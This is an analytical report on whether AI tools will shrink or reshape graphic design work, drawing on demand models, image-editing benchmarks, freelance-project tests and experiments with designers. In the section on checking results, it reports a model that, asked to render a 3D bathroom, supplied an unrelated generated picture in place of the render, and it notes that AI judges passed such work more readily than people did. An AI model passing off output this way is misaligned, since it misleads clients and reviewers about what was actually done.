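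Garicano uses travel agents as an example of a job that lost some of its tasks to automation. Online booking took over searching and ticketing, and employment is now more than 60 percent below its peak in the dot-com years. The agents who remained moved to expensive, complicated trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Graphic design could likewise lose most of its jobs, while the designers who remain are well paid and in demand.

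### How many more campaigns clients would order

How many jobs survive automation depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. The economist James Bessen developed some of the desktop publishing software that displaced typesetters in the 1980s, according to BU Law's *Automation Doesn’t Mean Automatic Unemployment* (2020).

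Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, gives a simple model that applies directly to the campaign. Let h be the hours a campaign takes, as a share of the original 100, and let the price fall in line with the hours. If the elasticity is a constant e, then:

number of campaigns = h^(−e) × the original number

total hours = h × h^(−e) = h^(1−e) × the original total

With the generator, each campaign takes 78 percent of the hours it took before (h = 0.78). If the elasticity of demand, e, is 0.5, clients order 113 campaigns for every 100 they ordered before, but total hours fall by 12 percent. If e is 1, they order 128 and total hours stay the same. If e is 1.5, they order 145 and total hours rise by 13 percent.

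At e = 0.5, the work would shift towards editing, as forecast. Across all campaigns, the hours spent on editing, repair and prompt direction would rise from 2,500 to about 4,400, but total paid hours would fall from 10,000 to about 8,800.

Now suppose better models halve the 31 hours of editing and repair. The campaign then takes 62.5 hours, and at e = 0.5, total hours are 21 percent below their original level. Editing, repair and prompt direction fall to 38 percent of the job, and concept and client contact make up most of the rest.

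All this assumes that clients still hire a designer. Bessen's model holds only if customers have no close substitute whose price is changing much, and a generator that clients use themselves is such a substitute. If the clients who ordered a fifth of the campaigns start making their own, every total falls by a further fifth.

| Change in designers' total hours | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
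| Campaign takes 78 hours | −12% | 0 | +13% |
| Campaign takes 62.5 hours | −21% | 0 | +26% |
| 78 hours, and a fifth of clients leave | −29% | −20% | −9% |
| 62.5 hours, and a fifth of clients leave | −37% | −20% | +1% |

When demand is elastic (e above 1), designers gain from further automation. Taken literally, the formula implies that their work grows without limit as the hours per campaign approach zero. One reason this can't happen, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), is that cheaper output expands an occupation only if technology can't easily replace the people in it as well. Another, from Bessen, is that elasticity tends to fall as a product gets cheaper. In the nineteenth century American cotton workers became nearly thirty times as productive, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so employment grew. Later most people had all the cloth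 they wanted. The industry went from more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, mostly because of technology and changing demand, though imports contributed.

It is unclear whether design today resembles cotton in its early or its late period. Many cafés have homemade menus and might pay for a good one if the price fell, but they are also the clients most likely to use a generator themselves. A festival needs one poster a year whatever it costs. For large advertisers, design may be a small part of the budget. If it makes up one-tenth of a campaign's budget, a 22 percent cut in the price of design lowers the total by only 2.2 percent, which is unlikely to prompt a second campaign. Such a client might order many more versions of each advertisement, which would restore some of the lost design hours.

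Prices don't have to fall in proportion to hours either. If designers keep charging the old fee and orders stay the same, they work 22 percent fewer hours for the same income, and their hourly pay rises by 28 percent. If clients insist on a lower rate for correcting a machine's draft, as translation agencies do, income falls by a larger percentage than hours do.

Work that designers lose may also go to other occupations. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, found that occupations that use computers had grown faster than others since 1980, partly by taking over work from other occupations. Marketing could grow this way if marketing assistants use image generators to make banners that designers would otherwise have made.

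### What would have to be measured

A survey might find that designers now spend half their time on editing, repair and prompt direction. That would fit a 13 percent rise in paid hours as well as a 29 percent fall. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* goes further than most forecasts by combining exposure to AI with the need for a human and the elasticity of demand, for more than 900 occupations. It checks the result against how people use ChatGPT, but usage can't reveal how many more posters a client would order at a lower price. To tell the cases in the table apart, researchers would need to measure:

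- the hours that comparable jobs take with and without a generator, task by task, including repair and rounds of revision
- what clients pay for those jobs, and whether the price falls as far as the hours do
- how many jobs clients order as prices change, compared with similar work that generators can't do, so that a recession doesn't look like automation
- how many clients stop hiring designers, and who makes their pictures instead
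- total paid hours and hourly pay, with beginners and experienced designers counted separately.

Freelance platforms record prices and orders, so they can supply some of this data. Payroll data can mislead because, as Gans warns, AI can change how long and how intensely people work without changing their recorded pay. For example, a salaried designer who repairs pictures until nine in the evening may appear in the figures as an ordinary full-time worker. Clients who leave are probably the hardest to count. A café owner who generates a menu at home never posts a job or asks for a quote, and may never have hired a designer.

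## How much of the editing image models can do themselves

Designers can move into editing only if clients still need people to do it. In early 2025, clients clearly did, at least for photographs. Models have improved a lot since then, and some can now also operate the editing software.

### Requests from a Photoshop forum

PhotoshopRequest is a Reddit forum where people post a picture and ask strangers to change it. In 2025 it received about 141 requests a day. *Understanding Generative AI Capabilities in Everyday Image Editing Tasks*, a study from that year, collected 83,000 requests made since 2013 and 305,000 edits that members posted in reply. Typical requests are to remove the third girl from the left or to turn a dog's fur black. About a third of the actions people asked for were deletions, and just over half the requests concerned people. A language model sorted the requests by how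 much creative freedom they left the editor. It rated 56 percent as low, meaning that any two competent editors would have produced much the same picture.

The researchers tested 49 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and ByteDance's SeedEdit, on 328 of the requests, with roughly equal numbers of low, medium and high freedom. The human edits came from the forum's "wizards", experienced members allowed to take paid requests. In a blind test, 122 people compared a wizard's edit with a model's and voted for the one that better fulfilled the request. They preferred the human edit in 66 percent of 4,359 votes and the model's in 26 percent, and the rest were ties.

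The researchers describe 33 percent as the share of the forum's requests that AI could handle. They calculated it by weighting the rate at which models won or tied on each kind of action, such as deleting or cropping, by how common that action was. The figure probably understates what the best models of the time could do, because it seems to pool strong models with weak ones. It almost matches the models' share of wins and ties in all the votes, whereas voters preferred the human edit only 54 percent of the time against the strongest group of models. An edit that loses a vote may also be good enough for the person who asked for it.

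The models did worst on the requests that left the least freedom, winning only 21 percent of the votes, compared with 31 percent on high-freedom requests such as turning a photograph into a fantasy scene. Cropping and zooming, which a person can do in seconds, were among their weakest actions. When a model lost, the most common reason (43 percent of cases) was that it had misinterpreted the request. Models also made unrequested changes: they smoothed skin, improved the features of pets and, worst of all, altered people's faces. When the researchers had GPT-4o repeatedly change the colour of a person's shirt, feeding each result back in, the person ended up looking like somebody else.

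In early 2025, a designer could have left the loose, inventive requests to a model and earned a living from the exact ones, much as the shift claim predicts. But most of the requests in the study were for edits to family snapshots, which don't have to match a brand or be suitable for professional printing. Only about one in ten concerned text or logos, according to the study's appendix. The models are also about twenty months old.

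### Exact edits in 2026

*ExpressEdit* tested five newer models in March 2026, including Google's Nano Banana 2 and the current models from OpenAI and xAI, and found that they still made unrequested changes and lacked precision. When asked to make a cartoon character smile, all five also altered pixels in the hair and clothes. The changes were too faint to bother most people, but they built up, and after eight edits in a row Nano Banana 2 Pro had visibly damaged the picture. All five models also failed to shrink the character's irises to half their diameter when asked.

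Masking the face doesn't entirely solve the problem. When users applied the earlier Nano Banana Pro to a selected region in Photoshop, the model tended to shift things slightly. The lines of the chin and earlobes then no longer met at the edge of the selection, and someone had to join them by hand.

*ExpressEdit*, a free Photoshop plug-in, instead has the user make a rough edit and the model finish it. To shrink the irises, the user selects them and scales them down with Photoshop's ordinary tool, which leaves white holes where the edges used to be. The user then brushes over the eyes and clicks a button, and about four seconds later the model has redrawn the region, including the shadows on the eyeballs. The plug-in can repair a generator's mistakes in the same way. In one image, the generator had muddled four bows on a character's outfit that should have alternated between blue and yellow.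 The user added a few dabs of the right colour, and the model redrew the bows correctly.

Painting those bows convincingly used to take real skill. Now the user has to notice that they are wrong and know what they should look like, which a fan of the character could do as well as an illustrator. People still do part of the repair, but almost anyone can do that part, so under Autor and Thompson's theory of expertise its price should fall.

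The evidence for *ExpressEdit* is thin, though. Its developers picked the examples, drew the corrections themselves and didn't test it with other users. They worked only with cartoon characters, whose flat colour makes small flaws easy to see. Even with these, 35 of the plug-in's 135 expressions didn't come out reliably unless the user first adjusted the picture by hand.

General-purpose models now adjust colour and light about as well as at least one specialised program. *ATune* (2026), a program that retouches photographs by setting the controls of an image editor, was compared side by side with two of these models in November. Its edits won 54 percent of the votes against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and half the votes against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. These comparisons were between programs, so they can't be used to update the forum's 33 percent. They also show how much retouching depends on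 taste, since a single rater agreed with the majority of the others only two-thirds of the time.

Choosing how strong to make an effect seems to be harder for AI than choosing the effect. *GoldiBench* (2026), subtitled "Right Tools, Wrong Amount", tests this judgement. It collects 960 posts from PhotoshopRequest and three other forums and classifies the edits by whether the person had named a command and, if so, whether they had said how much of it to apply. A festival organiser who wants the sunset "a bit warmer" has specified neither, but a designer who knows the organiser has a fair idea of how much warmer to make it.

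### Assembling a layered file

Much of a designer's editing is fitting pictures and type together. Shuai and colleagues automated this in PSDesigner, which builds a layered Photoshop file from a written request. One test request was for a cosy poster for a bakery's opening, with a chocolate cake surrounded by cupcakes. The system handles such a request in four steps.

1. A language model lists the things the poster needs, such as the cake, the cupcakes and the title. The system then finds pictures of them online or in a database, or generates them.
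2. A second model, the planner, looks at the unfinished poster and the next item, and chooses commands and values for placing it: where it goes, how large it is, whether it has a shadow.
3. A plug-in runs the commands inside Photoshop. It has more than 70 to choose from.
4. The planner looks at the result, corrects any layer that now looks wrong, and goes back to step 2 until it has used every item.

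Shuai and colleagues taught the planner step 2 by taking professional files apart and having it predict how the next layer was added. For step 4, they altered a layer, for example by moving it or changing its opacity, and trained the planner to restore it. When they switched off this correcting step, the layout score for simple designs fell from 7.4 out of 10 to 5.9.

People who compared PSDesigner with five other systems gave it the highest score for layout, 9.1, followed by PosterCraft at 8.2. They rated PosterCraft and Canva's design assistant slightly higher than PSDesigner for overall quality, but both produce flat pictures.

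In a second test, closer to a designer's ordinary work, PSDesigner received all the pictures and text of an existing design and had to arrange them. The test included simple designs, from a collection that averages about four layers per design, and complex ones, which were 200 Photoshop files with many nested layers.

| Score out of 10 | Simple designs, original version | Simple designs, PSDesigner | Complex designs, PSDesigner |
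|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 8.1 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Layout | 9.2 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Colour harmony | 8.9 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Innovation | 7.1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

On simple designs, PSDesigner nearly matched the originals for quality but fell well short of them on layout and colour, and its layouts got worse as the files became more complicated. All the scores in this table come from an AI model in the Qwen family. PSDesigner's planner belongs to the same family, so PSDesigner's scores may be too high. The planner is small by current standards, at about seven billion parameters, and a stronger one could probably do better with the same commands.

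The plug-in passes PSDesigner's commands straight to Photoshop, so PSDesigner never has to find anything in a menu. *PSBench* tests agents on the harder job of operating Photoshop through its menus and panels, as a person does. Its 600 tasks, at three levels of difficulty, come from official tutorials and common professional routines.

### Whole freelance projects

Clients usually buy a finished job rather than a single edit or layout. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do such jobs from start to finish. It uses 240 completed projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, each with its brief, input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the brief and the files and has to produce everything the client ordered. Three people then compare its work with the professional's,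 and the agent succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its version as at least equally good.

| Date | Best agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November one from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Other leading models are well behind. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each completed about 21 percent.

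Some of the improvement up to July came from a better setup. In 2025 one group of agents had to stop after an hour by default. By July an agent could take up to 24 hours on a project and use more than thirty professional programs, including GIMP, Inkscape and Scribus, the free counterparts of Photoshop, Illustrator and InDesign. A second agent checked the work as a fussy client would and sent it back for revision. But Opus 4.8 completed only half as many projects as Fable 5 in July with the same tools, though on a smaller budget, so better models probably explain most of the improvement.

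The 41.3 percent covers everything from architecture to sound editing. Graphic design is one of the seven largest categories, and its rate could be quite different. In 2025 the rate was probably above average for single pictures, because Mazeika and colleagues found that the few successes were mostly creative projects, including logos and advertisements. Agents did worse when the parts of a job had to match or the client needed a particular kind of file. About 15 percent of their deliverables were inconsistent across files, and 18 percent contained corrupted files. Judges were trained to look out for pixel images where the brief required vector graphics, which a printer can enlarge without blurring. In July, Fable 5 made a smoother animated advertisement for a tree-care company than earlier models had, but the Center for AI Safety wrote that a client still wouldn't accept it as finished.

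The index is a better test of how a design looks than of whether someone can edit the file later. Judges view the work in a web browser, and their viewer doesn't show all of the more complicated layer effects in Photoshop files. An agent could deliver a good-looking poster with disorganized layers, and the judges might not notice, though the festival's designer would when opening the file next year to change the date.

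The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken professionals longer, so the length of a job does not protect designers. In July, models still could not do some work that is quick for a person, such as transcribing music, but they took minutes to finish digital art that would have taken a person hours.

Price may protect professionals a little. In July the budget for Fable 5 was up to $150 a project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each success would have cost about $950, compared with an average professional fee of $633. At November's success rate, the same budget would bring the cost per success down to about $360. Neither estimate includes the time someone would need to work out which attempts succeeded.

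### Who checks the result

The evidence for relying on people is strongest when it comes to checking the work. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. It adjusted the agent until its verdicts on older models matched the human ones overall, then had it judge newer models. The agent passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people had passed 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and render a picture of it. It built a crude, misshapen 3D model and, instead of rendering it, supplied an attractive picture from an image generator. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see that the two didn't match.

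The same bias towards AI work appears in simpler editing tasks. In the PhotoshopRequest study, OpenAI's o1 chose GPT-4o's edits over the wizards' 84 percent of the time, although human voters had strongly preferred the wizards' edits. Eight of nine automated judges chose *ATune*'s edits over those of two older retouching programs, but people gave *ATune* only 46 percent of their votes. Results from benchmarks that rely on AI judges, including many image-editing leaderboards, therefore deserve some suspicion.

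Clients who can't trust a model to check a model's work need a person to do it, but checking takes much less time than editing. The judges of the Remote Labor Index took about 11 minutes on average to assess a project that had typically taken a professional more than a day. They could compare it with the professional's version. A designer without one would be slower, but surely not by enough to make up for the lost hours of editing. AI checkers are also useful before they are reliable. The Center for AI Safety's agent ranked the models almost correctly, and the critic that sent work back for revision improved the results.

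### Unclear briefs, revisions and brands

Every project in the Remote Labor Index has a complete brief. The freelancers supplied the briefs after finishing the jobs, and the researchers checked that each one contained everything an agent would need. The researchers left out work that depends on talking to the client or belonging to a team, and told the agents not to ask questions. An agent with a brief as vague as the folk festival's would have to guess what the organiser wanted.

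In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect higher scores on the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests to go with greater usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even a very high score wouldn't mean AI could do the whole job. A later experiment at their organisation, the research group Epoch AI, supports this argument. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. None of the tasks involved design, but one of the six models was Fable 5.2, which completed 41 percent of the freelance projects.

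Revisions also get little attention. The voters in the PhotoshopRequest study judged one edit of each picture, with no follow-up requests such as undoing a change to the sky. The experiments with GPT-4o's shirts and the cartoon character suggest that several rounds of edits are risky if a model redraws the picture each time. An agent that works in a layered file avoids most of that risk, but it is unclear whether agents can build sound layered files, since PSDesigner's scores on complex ones were still mediocre.

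Brand consistency is harder to test because it extends over many jobs. A designer who looks after a brewery's labels has to make the spring label look related to last autumn's, and a single freelance project contains none of this history. Some of it is easy to give to an agent, which could read the old labels and the owner's emails faster than a designer new to the brewery, but anything the owner said only over the phone would still be missing.

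## Experiments in which designers work with and without AI

An AI agent that finishes a freelance project alone competes with designers, but designers and clients can also use the tools themselves. In that case, the amount of work left for designers depends on how much the tools help them and how closely untrained people with the same tools can match their results. Researchers have tested both, mostly with small groups and often with models that are now years old.

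### Time saved on interface edits

The newest trial comes from Figma, which makes a program that designers use to lay out apps and websites. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) tested Figma Make, a feature that changes a design in response to written instructions. An outside research firm, MeasuringU, recruited 50 product designers, who design the screens of digital products, and 50 product managers, who decide what those products should do. All had at least two years' experience and opened a Figma file at least once a month. A random half of each group used Make, and the other half edited by hand.

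Every participant received the same three tasks on the screens of a social media app: make a dark version of a post, add a "Help & Support" option to a settings menu, and build a comment panel that opens when someone clicks an icon. A picture showed what each result should look like, and a moderator stopped the clock only when the participant's version matched it. People with Make could send as many prompts as they liked and could also finish the work by hand. On average, they sent about three prompts for each of the first two tasks and five for the comment panel.

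With the three jobs weighted equally, people with Make took about 20 percent less time. Managers gained the most. In the table, "unclear" marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| Job | Designers' time with Make | Managers' time with Make | Share of managers who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark version | 1 min 21 s longer (unclear) | 3 min 13 s shorter (unclear) | +9 points (unclear) |
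| Settings menu | 1 min 10 s shorter (unclear) | 4 min 34 s shorter | +13 points (unclear) |
| Comment panel | 7 min 41 s shorter | 15 min shorter | +38 points |

Make clearly helped designers only on the comment panel, the hardest job, where it cut their time by 26 percent. If anything, they were slower with Make on the dark version. An experienced designer can probably change a few colours by hand about as fast as they can describe the change, as the Adobe designer who defended editing by hand would expect.

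Whether Make saved designers time overall depends on how the results for each job are combined. One of the paper's statistical models estimates the effect on each job separately and then adds the minutes, giving a total saving of 7 minutes 30 seconds, or 17 percent. The comment panel has the most influence on this total because it took designers about three times as long as either of the other jobs. The p-value is 0.049, meaning that if Make had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 5 percent of such trials. This is just below 0.05, the conventional cutoff for statistical significance.

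A second model appears to be based on the assumption that Make changes a designer's time by the same percentage on every job, so the dark version counts as much as the panel. Going by the average times, designers with Make took roughly 17 percent longer on the dark version, 13 percent less on the menu and 26 percent less on the panel, an average saving of about 7 percent. The second model's own estimate is a saving of 8 percent, or three minutes, and isn't significant. The two models' results are compatible, since the margin of error for the first covers any saving from nothing to 15 minutes, and for the second anything from a loss of four minutes to a saving of ten. Twenty-five designers per group were too few to settle how much time Make saves, if any.

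Both models include only finished jobs. The managers who completed the comment panel without Make were probably the more skilled ones, so the trial may understate how much Make helped managers. It could overstate how much Make helped designers, because the share of designers who finished was 7 percentage points lower with Make on the dark version and 11 points lower on the menu. Those gaps may be chance, but if they are real, the timings leave out some designers for whom Make worked badly.

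Figma was also testing its own product, although MeasuringU ran the sessions and the paper reports the weak results for designers. Make sometimes failed to produce an editable design, and the lost time was counted, so a more reliable version might save more time. A larger limitation is that everyone worked towards a picture of the finished result, so nobody had to find out what a client wanted or decide what would look good.

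Interface design also differs from image-making, because a settings menu consists of standard parts from a company's library, whereas a picture of a heron playing a fiddle has to be drawn. The trial is therefore more relevant to a graphic designer's layout work than to illustration.

### Advertisements made with DALL·E 2

Fu, Bin and colleagues (2024), in *Creativity in the Age of AI*, ran an experiment closer to ordinary graphic design. They asked 36 people with design experience to make square social media advertisements for a research group's new website. Each person worked for 25 minutes with DALL·E 2, through ChatGPT, and for 25 minutes without AI, using any other tools they liked. Half started with AI. In the AI session, they could also use ordinary software to correct lettering or cut out parts of a picture by hand.

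Five members of the research group acted as the client and rated 105 designs without knowing how people had made them. On a seven-point scale, they gave the AI-assisted designs 3.9 for creativity and the others 3.5, a difference of 13 percent. They also found the AI-assisted designs 23 percent weirder. They saw no clear difference in visual appeal, in how well the designs represented the group, or in how well the advertisements would perform. (Whether the public would have clicked on them is a separate matter.)

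The raters liked the bright colours of the AI-assisted designs and the variety of children in them. One rater complained that designs made without AI overused stock pictures of white human hands with white robot hands. But raters called several AI-assisted designs too busy, found lettering illegible and thought one face uncanny. In one picture, a figure standing beside a child looked like an adult, and a rater found the hand on the child disturbing.

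The complaints about lettering are now out of date, but crowded layouts and a misplaced hand are partly failures of selection and editing. The participants could have rejected or corrected those pictures, and someone would still need to notice such faults even with a better generator.

The experiment also tests Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring argument, because participants had the same 25 minutes in both sessions and could spend any time the generator saved on the rest of the advertisement. But the clients didn't expect the AI-assisted advertisements to work any better. The test is weak because 25 minutes leave little time to improve a concept, and DALL·E 2's errors probably used up some of it.

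The results may not apply to professionals. Fu and colleagues recruited mainly through a university and professional channels, and 34 of the 36 participants were under 30. Clients didn't find the advertisements more useful when the people who made them rated their own design skill highly. Fu and colleagues call the five raters experts, but their expertise was in their own research group rather than in design. Using clients as raters is reasonable in an experiment about commissions, since clients decide what to pay for.

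### Getting stuck on the first picture

When designers use generators for early ideas, seeing many pictures quickly can narrow their thinking as well as broaden it. Design researchers call it fixation when a person sees an example and keeps reusing its features, often without realising it.

Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, tested 60 people for design fixation. Most were in their twenties, and all had some experience of visual design. Each had 20 minutes to sketch as many characters as possible for a friendly chatbot, after seeing an example with 14 distinctive features. Twenty people worked without help, twenty could search Google Images, and twenty could use Midjourney V4, the default version in May 2023. To measure fixation, two raters who didn't know the experiment's purpose counted how many of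 the 14 features appeared in each sketch.

By the study's estimates, a typical sketch shared about three features with the example when people worked without help, nearly five when they used Midjourney, and about four and a half when they used Google Images. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from looking at other pictures while sketching, whether or not AI made them.

The paper also reports that people with Midjourney produced fewer and less varied ideas, but the evidence for this is weaker. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues estimate a 76 percent probability that Midjourney reduced the number of sketches and an 86 percent probability that it reduced their variety. People made fewer sketches because they can't sketch while typing prompts. Once the researchers accounted for time spent sketching, they found no clear effect of Midjourney on the number of sketches. Originality fell only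 slightly.

Participants became fixated both while writing prompts and while sketching from the results. Some fixated on Midjourney's pictures instead of the example. Midjourney V4 is long out of date, but it isn't clear that a better model would prevent fixation, and it may make fixation worse if polished pictures are harder to abandon than rough ones.

Li and colleagues saw something similar in 2026, when they asked their eight image-makers to work on a job of their own by prompting in a chat. A marketing manager wanted a clay-style graphic for a mobile game but forgot to specify the style in the prompt. The model used an animated style, and the manager never corrected it during the session and was surprised when the researchers pointed it out. An account manager making a picture for staff training gave no details of the people in it. The model filled in their faces, uniforms and apparent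 backgrounds, and the account manager soon stopped making major changes, saying, "I'm just reacting to what it's already created."

### What an editable plan adds to a prompt

reComposer, the program that Li and colleagues built, tries to prevent this by putting off the finished picture. It works in five steps.

1. The user describes the picture. A language model asks about anything important that is missing and lists what the generator would otherwise assume.
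2. The program turns the description into a plan with separate elements, such as subject, composition, lighting, palette and lettering. It chooses elements to suit the job, so a flat icon may have no lighting.
3. The user changes each element in whatever way suits it, for example by dragging objects around, picking colour swatches or uploading a sketch.
4. The user decides how strictly the generator must follow each element, from ignoring it to treating it as fixed.
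5. The program combines the elements into a detailed prompt with reference pictures, and the generator makes the image.

With such a plan, the designer of the festival poster could fix the heron's position to leave room for the title and use the generator to try different versions of the evening light. In a chat, the next revision might move the heron. One of the eight participants found that asking a chat model to zoom in could change the whole layout.

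Each of the eight participants used both methods. They made an average of 11.4 changes to the generated images with reComposer and 4.8 in the chat, and six wanted to use reComposer at work. Nobody compared the quality of the finished images. Participants may have made more changes with reComposer because they had better control, because they enjoyed trying a new tool, or because they had more to correct. The researchers recruited all eight from one company.

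A second test suggests that any benefit comes from the decisions people make with the plan, which gives them more places to intervene. Li and colleagues ran reComposer on standard sets of prompts without a person involved, and compared its pictures with those the same generator made directly from the prompts. On one benchmark the scores were nearly identical. On another, reComposer scored 56.9 out of 100 and direct prompting scored 60.2, partly because reComposer often got the requested text wrong.

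The participants spent their time making decisions about colour, arrangement and style, and left the drawing to a model. This fits well with the claim that AI shifts design work from drawing to making decisions. But the participants didn't always want to make those decisions. A machine-learning engineer was happy to let the model choose the colours, saying that colour was a personal weak point.

Two of the designers, who prepare material for scientists and corporate partners, saw another use for the plan. They could fix the colours and style, then let those clients change the subject and composition on their own. The designer would set the rules once, and the client would take over much of the work by doing the prompting for every later picture.

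### How much the wording of a prompt matters

People can be good at prompt direction only if generators respond to the details of a prompt. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much the wording matters in an online experiment with 1,893 people in December 2023. Each participant saw a target picture and had to reproduce it as closely as possible in at least ten attempts. Participants were randomly assigned DALL·E 2, the newer DALL·E 3, or a version of DALL·E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge.

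The researchers scored each result with CLIP, a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. A score of 1 means the two lists match completely. People using DALL·E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL·E 2, a fairly small difference of about a fifth of the standard deviation.

To find out where this gain came from, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts written for DALL·E 2 through DALL·E 3. The scores rose by 0.0084, about half of the total gain. The other half came from the prompts people wrote for DALL·E 3, which were 24 percent longer and more often built on an earlier attempt. These prompts gave no clear advantage in DALL·E 2, which apparently couldn't use the extra detail.

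When GPT-4 automatically rewrote users' prompts, the gain from DALL·E 3 fell by 58 percent. GPT-4 often added unnecessary details or subtly changed what the user asked for, which makes it harder to copy a particular picture. Someone with only a vague idea might welcome the additions. These models are now old, so the figures are of historical interest, but a designer matching an existing brand still faces the same conflict between following a target and improving a picture in general.

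All this shows that prompts matter, but not that writing them requires a profession. None of the participants was an expert at prompting, and they improved by trial and error in a session of about 22 minutes. The weaker performers also gained more from the better model. Jahani and colleagues had predicted this with a small piece of theory. Let θ be the model's capability, s the user's skill and x the effort the user puts into prompts. The quality of the picture is then:

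Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Each unit of effort costs the user k. A sensible user stops when a little more effort would add less quality than it costs, which happens when e^(−θsx) = k/(θs). The final quality is therefore:

Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

Suppose k is 0.05, a skilled user has s = 1 and an unskilled one has s = 0.5. With a model of capability 0.5, the skilled user reaches 0.90 and the unskilled user reaches 0.80. Doubling the capability to 1 raises these to 0.95 and 0.90, which halves the skilled user's lead from 0.10 to 0.05.

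This result is partly due to the formula, which has a maximum of 1 that everyone approaches as models improve. A maximum makes sense for copying a picture, where nobody can do better than a perfect copy, but less so for an original campaign, where a skilled designer might use a better model to attempt something more ambitious.

### Whether prompt direction is a designer's skill

Ashley Still of Adobe argued that designers would always get better results from a generator than other people. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus et al., 2025) comes closest to testing this claim. It compared 50 professional artists, with an average of 22 years in visual art, with 49 laypeople of similar education and language background. Everyone wrote prompts of up to 30 words for SDXL Turbo, a fast generator from 2023. In four trials they tried to copy a picture, and in four others they tried to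 make one as different from the original as possible, although the start of the prompt was fixed.

The artists did better at both tasks, even after the researchers allowed for experience with AI. They were also more likely to name a style, which tended to improve the results. But the differences were tiny. In the copying task, the artists' pictures typically scored about 0.9 on CLIP's scale of similarity, and the laypeople's scored 0.03 lower. Whether someone was an artist explained about 3 percent of the variation in copying and 1 percent in the other task.

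Participants also chose the best of four pictures after each prompt, and here the artists had no advantage. The four pictures were usually almost the same, so artists may still have a better eye. An art director choosing from thirty different pictures of a heron has a much harder decision, which this experiment doesn't test.

Eisenmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024 that could look at the pictures and write prompts. It matched the average artist at copying and did slightly better at making something different, but the best individual results all came from people. Its pictures were also less varied than the artists'. Scores for making something different measured only distance from the original, so a high score doesn't mean that anyone would have liked the picture.

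*AtelierEval* (2026) found a much larger gap, but it grouped people by their skill with image generators, not by whether they were designers. It tested 24 novices, 24 skilled users and eight language models on 360 tasks, such as meeting a list of exact requirements or reproducing a picture. Neither the people nor the models could revise a prompt after seeing the result. An AI judge, which agreed with human experts almost as closely as they agreed with one another, checked how many requirements each picture met. The table gives the results with an OpenAI generator, for the best of three leading language models of the time.

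| Who wrote the prompt | Exact requirements met | Features of a target picture matched |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (task text pasted in unchanged) | 69.6% | not tested |
| Novices | 62.8% | 43.8% |
| Skilled users | 81.5% | 70.4% |
| Best language model | 48.6% | 77.5% |

With this generator, novices did worse at meeting exact requirements than if they had pasted in the task text. Skilled users did much better, so there is clearly a skill to learn. The language models were good at describing a picture they could see but poor at meeting exact requirements. *AtelierEval* attributes the poor results to the generator's internal rewriting of prompts, which conflicts with the language models' own rewriting. With Flux Pro, a generator that doesn't rewrite prompts, the leading language models' prompts did somewhat better than the pasted text but still far worse than those of skilled people.

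The language models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may have less of this weakness. Software that asks users the right questions may also reduce the advantage of skilled users. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), 128 people rated how well a generator's pictures matched what they had wanted. With ordinary prompting, the average rating was 19.7 among people who used generators every week and 17.6 among the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. With a system that helped them work out the prompt, the averages were 21.8 for weekly users and 21.9 for the others.

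Prompt direction therefore appears to be a skill, but practice with generators seems to matter more than training in art. A marketing assistant who makes pictures with Midjourney every day may write better prompts than a typographer who avoids it. Artists have a small advantage, at least when they write short prompts without revising them. It is still unclear whether trained graphic designers have a larger advantage when they can revise, mark up a picture or choose among very different results.

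### Whether the tools narrow designers' lead

In an experiment by Eisenmann and colleagues, professional artists and laypeople performed nearly equally well with an image generator. The artists would surely have done much better than the laypeople at drawing by hand, but the experiment had no drawing task for comparison. Two other experiments compare designers and non-designers both with and without a tool.

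Based on the model that estimates the two professions separately, managers in the Figma trial who edited by hand took about 26 minutes longer than designers who did the same. When both used Make, the gap shrank to about seven and a half minutes. Managers with Make were still about four and a half minutes slower than designers without it. More managers finished the hardest job with Make than by hand.

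*LayoutShop* (2026) describes a program that arranges an article's text and pictures, and compares it with a traditional editor. Designers and novices laid out eight articles, and 100 other people rated the quality of the 48 results on a five-point scale. With the traditional editor, designers averaged 3.35 and novices scored lower. With LayoutShop, designers averaged 3.59 and novices 3.55, so novices using the program scored higher than designers using the traditional editor.

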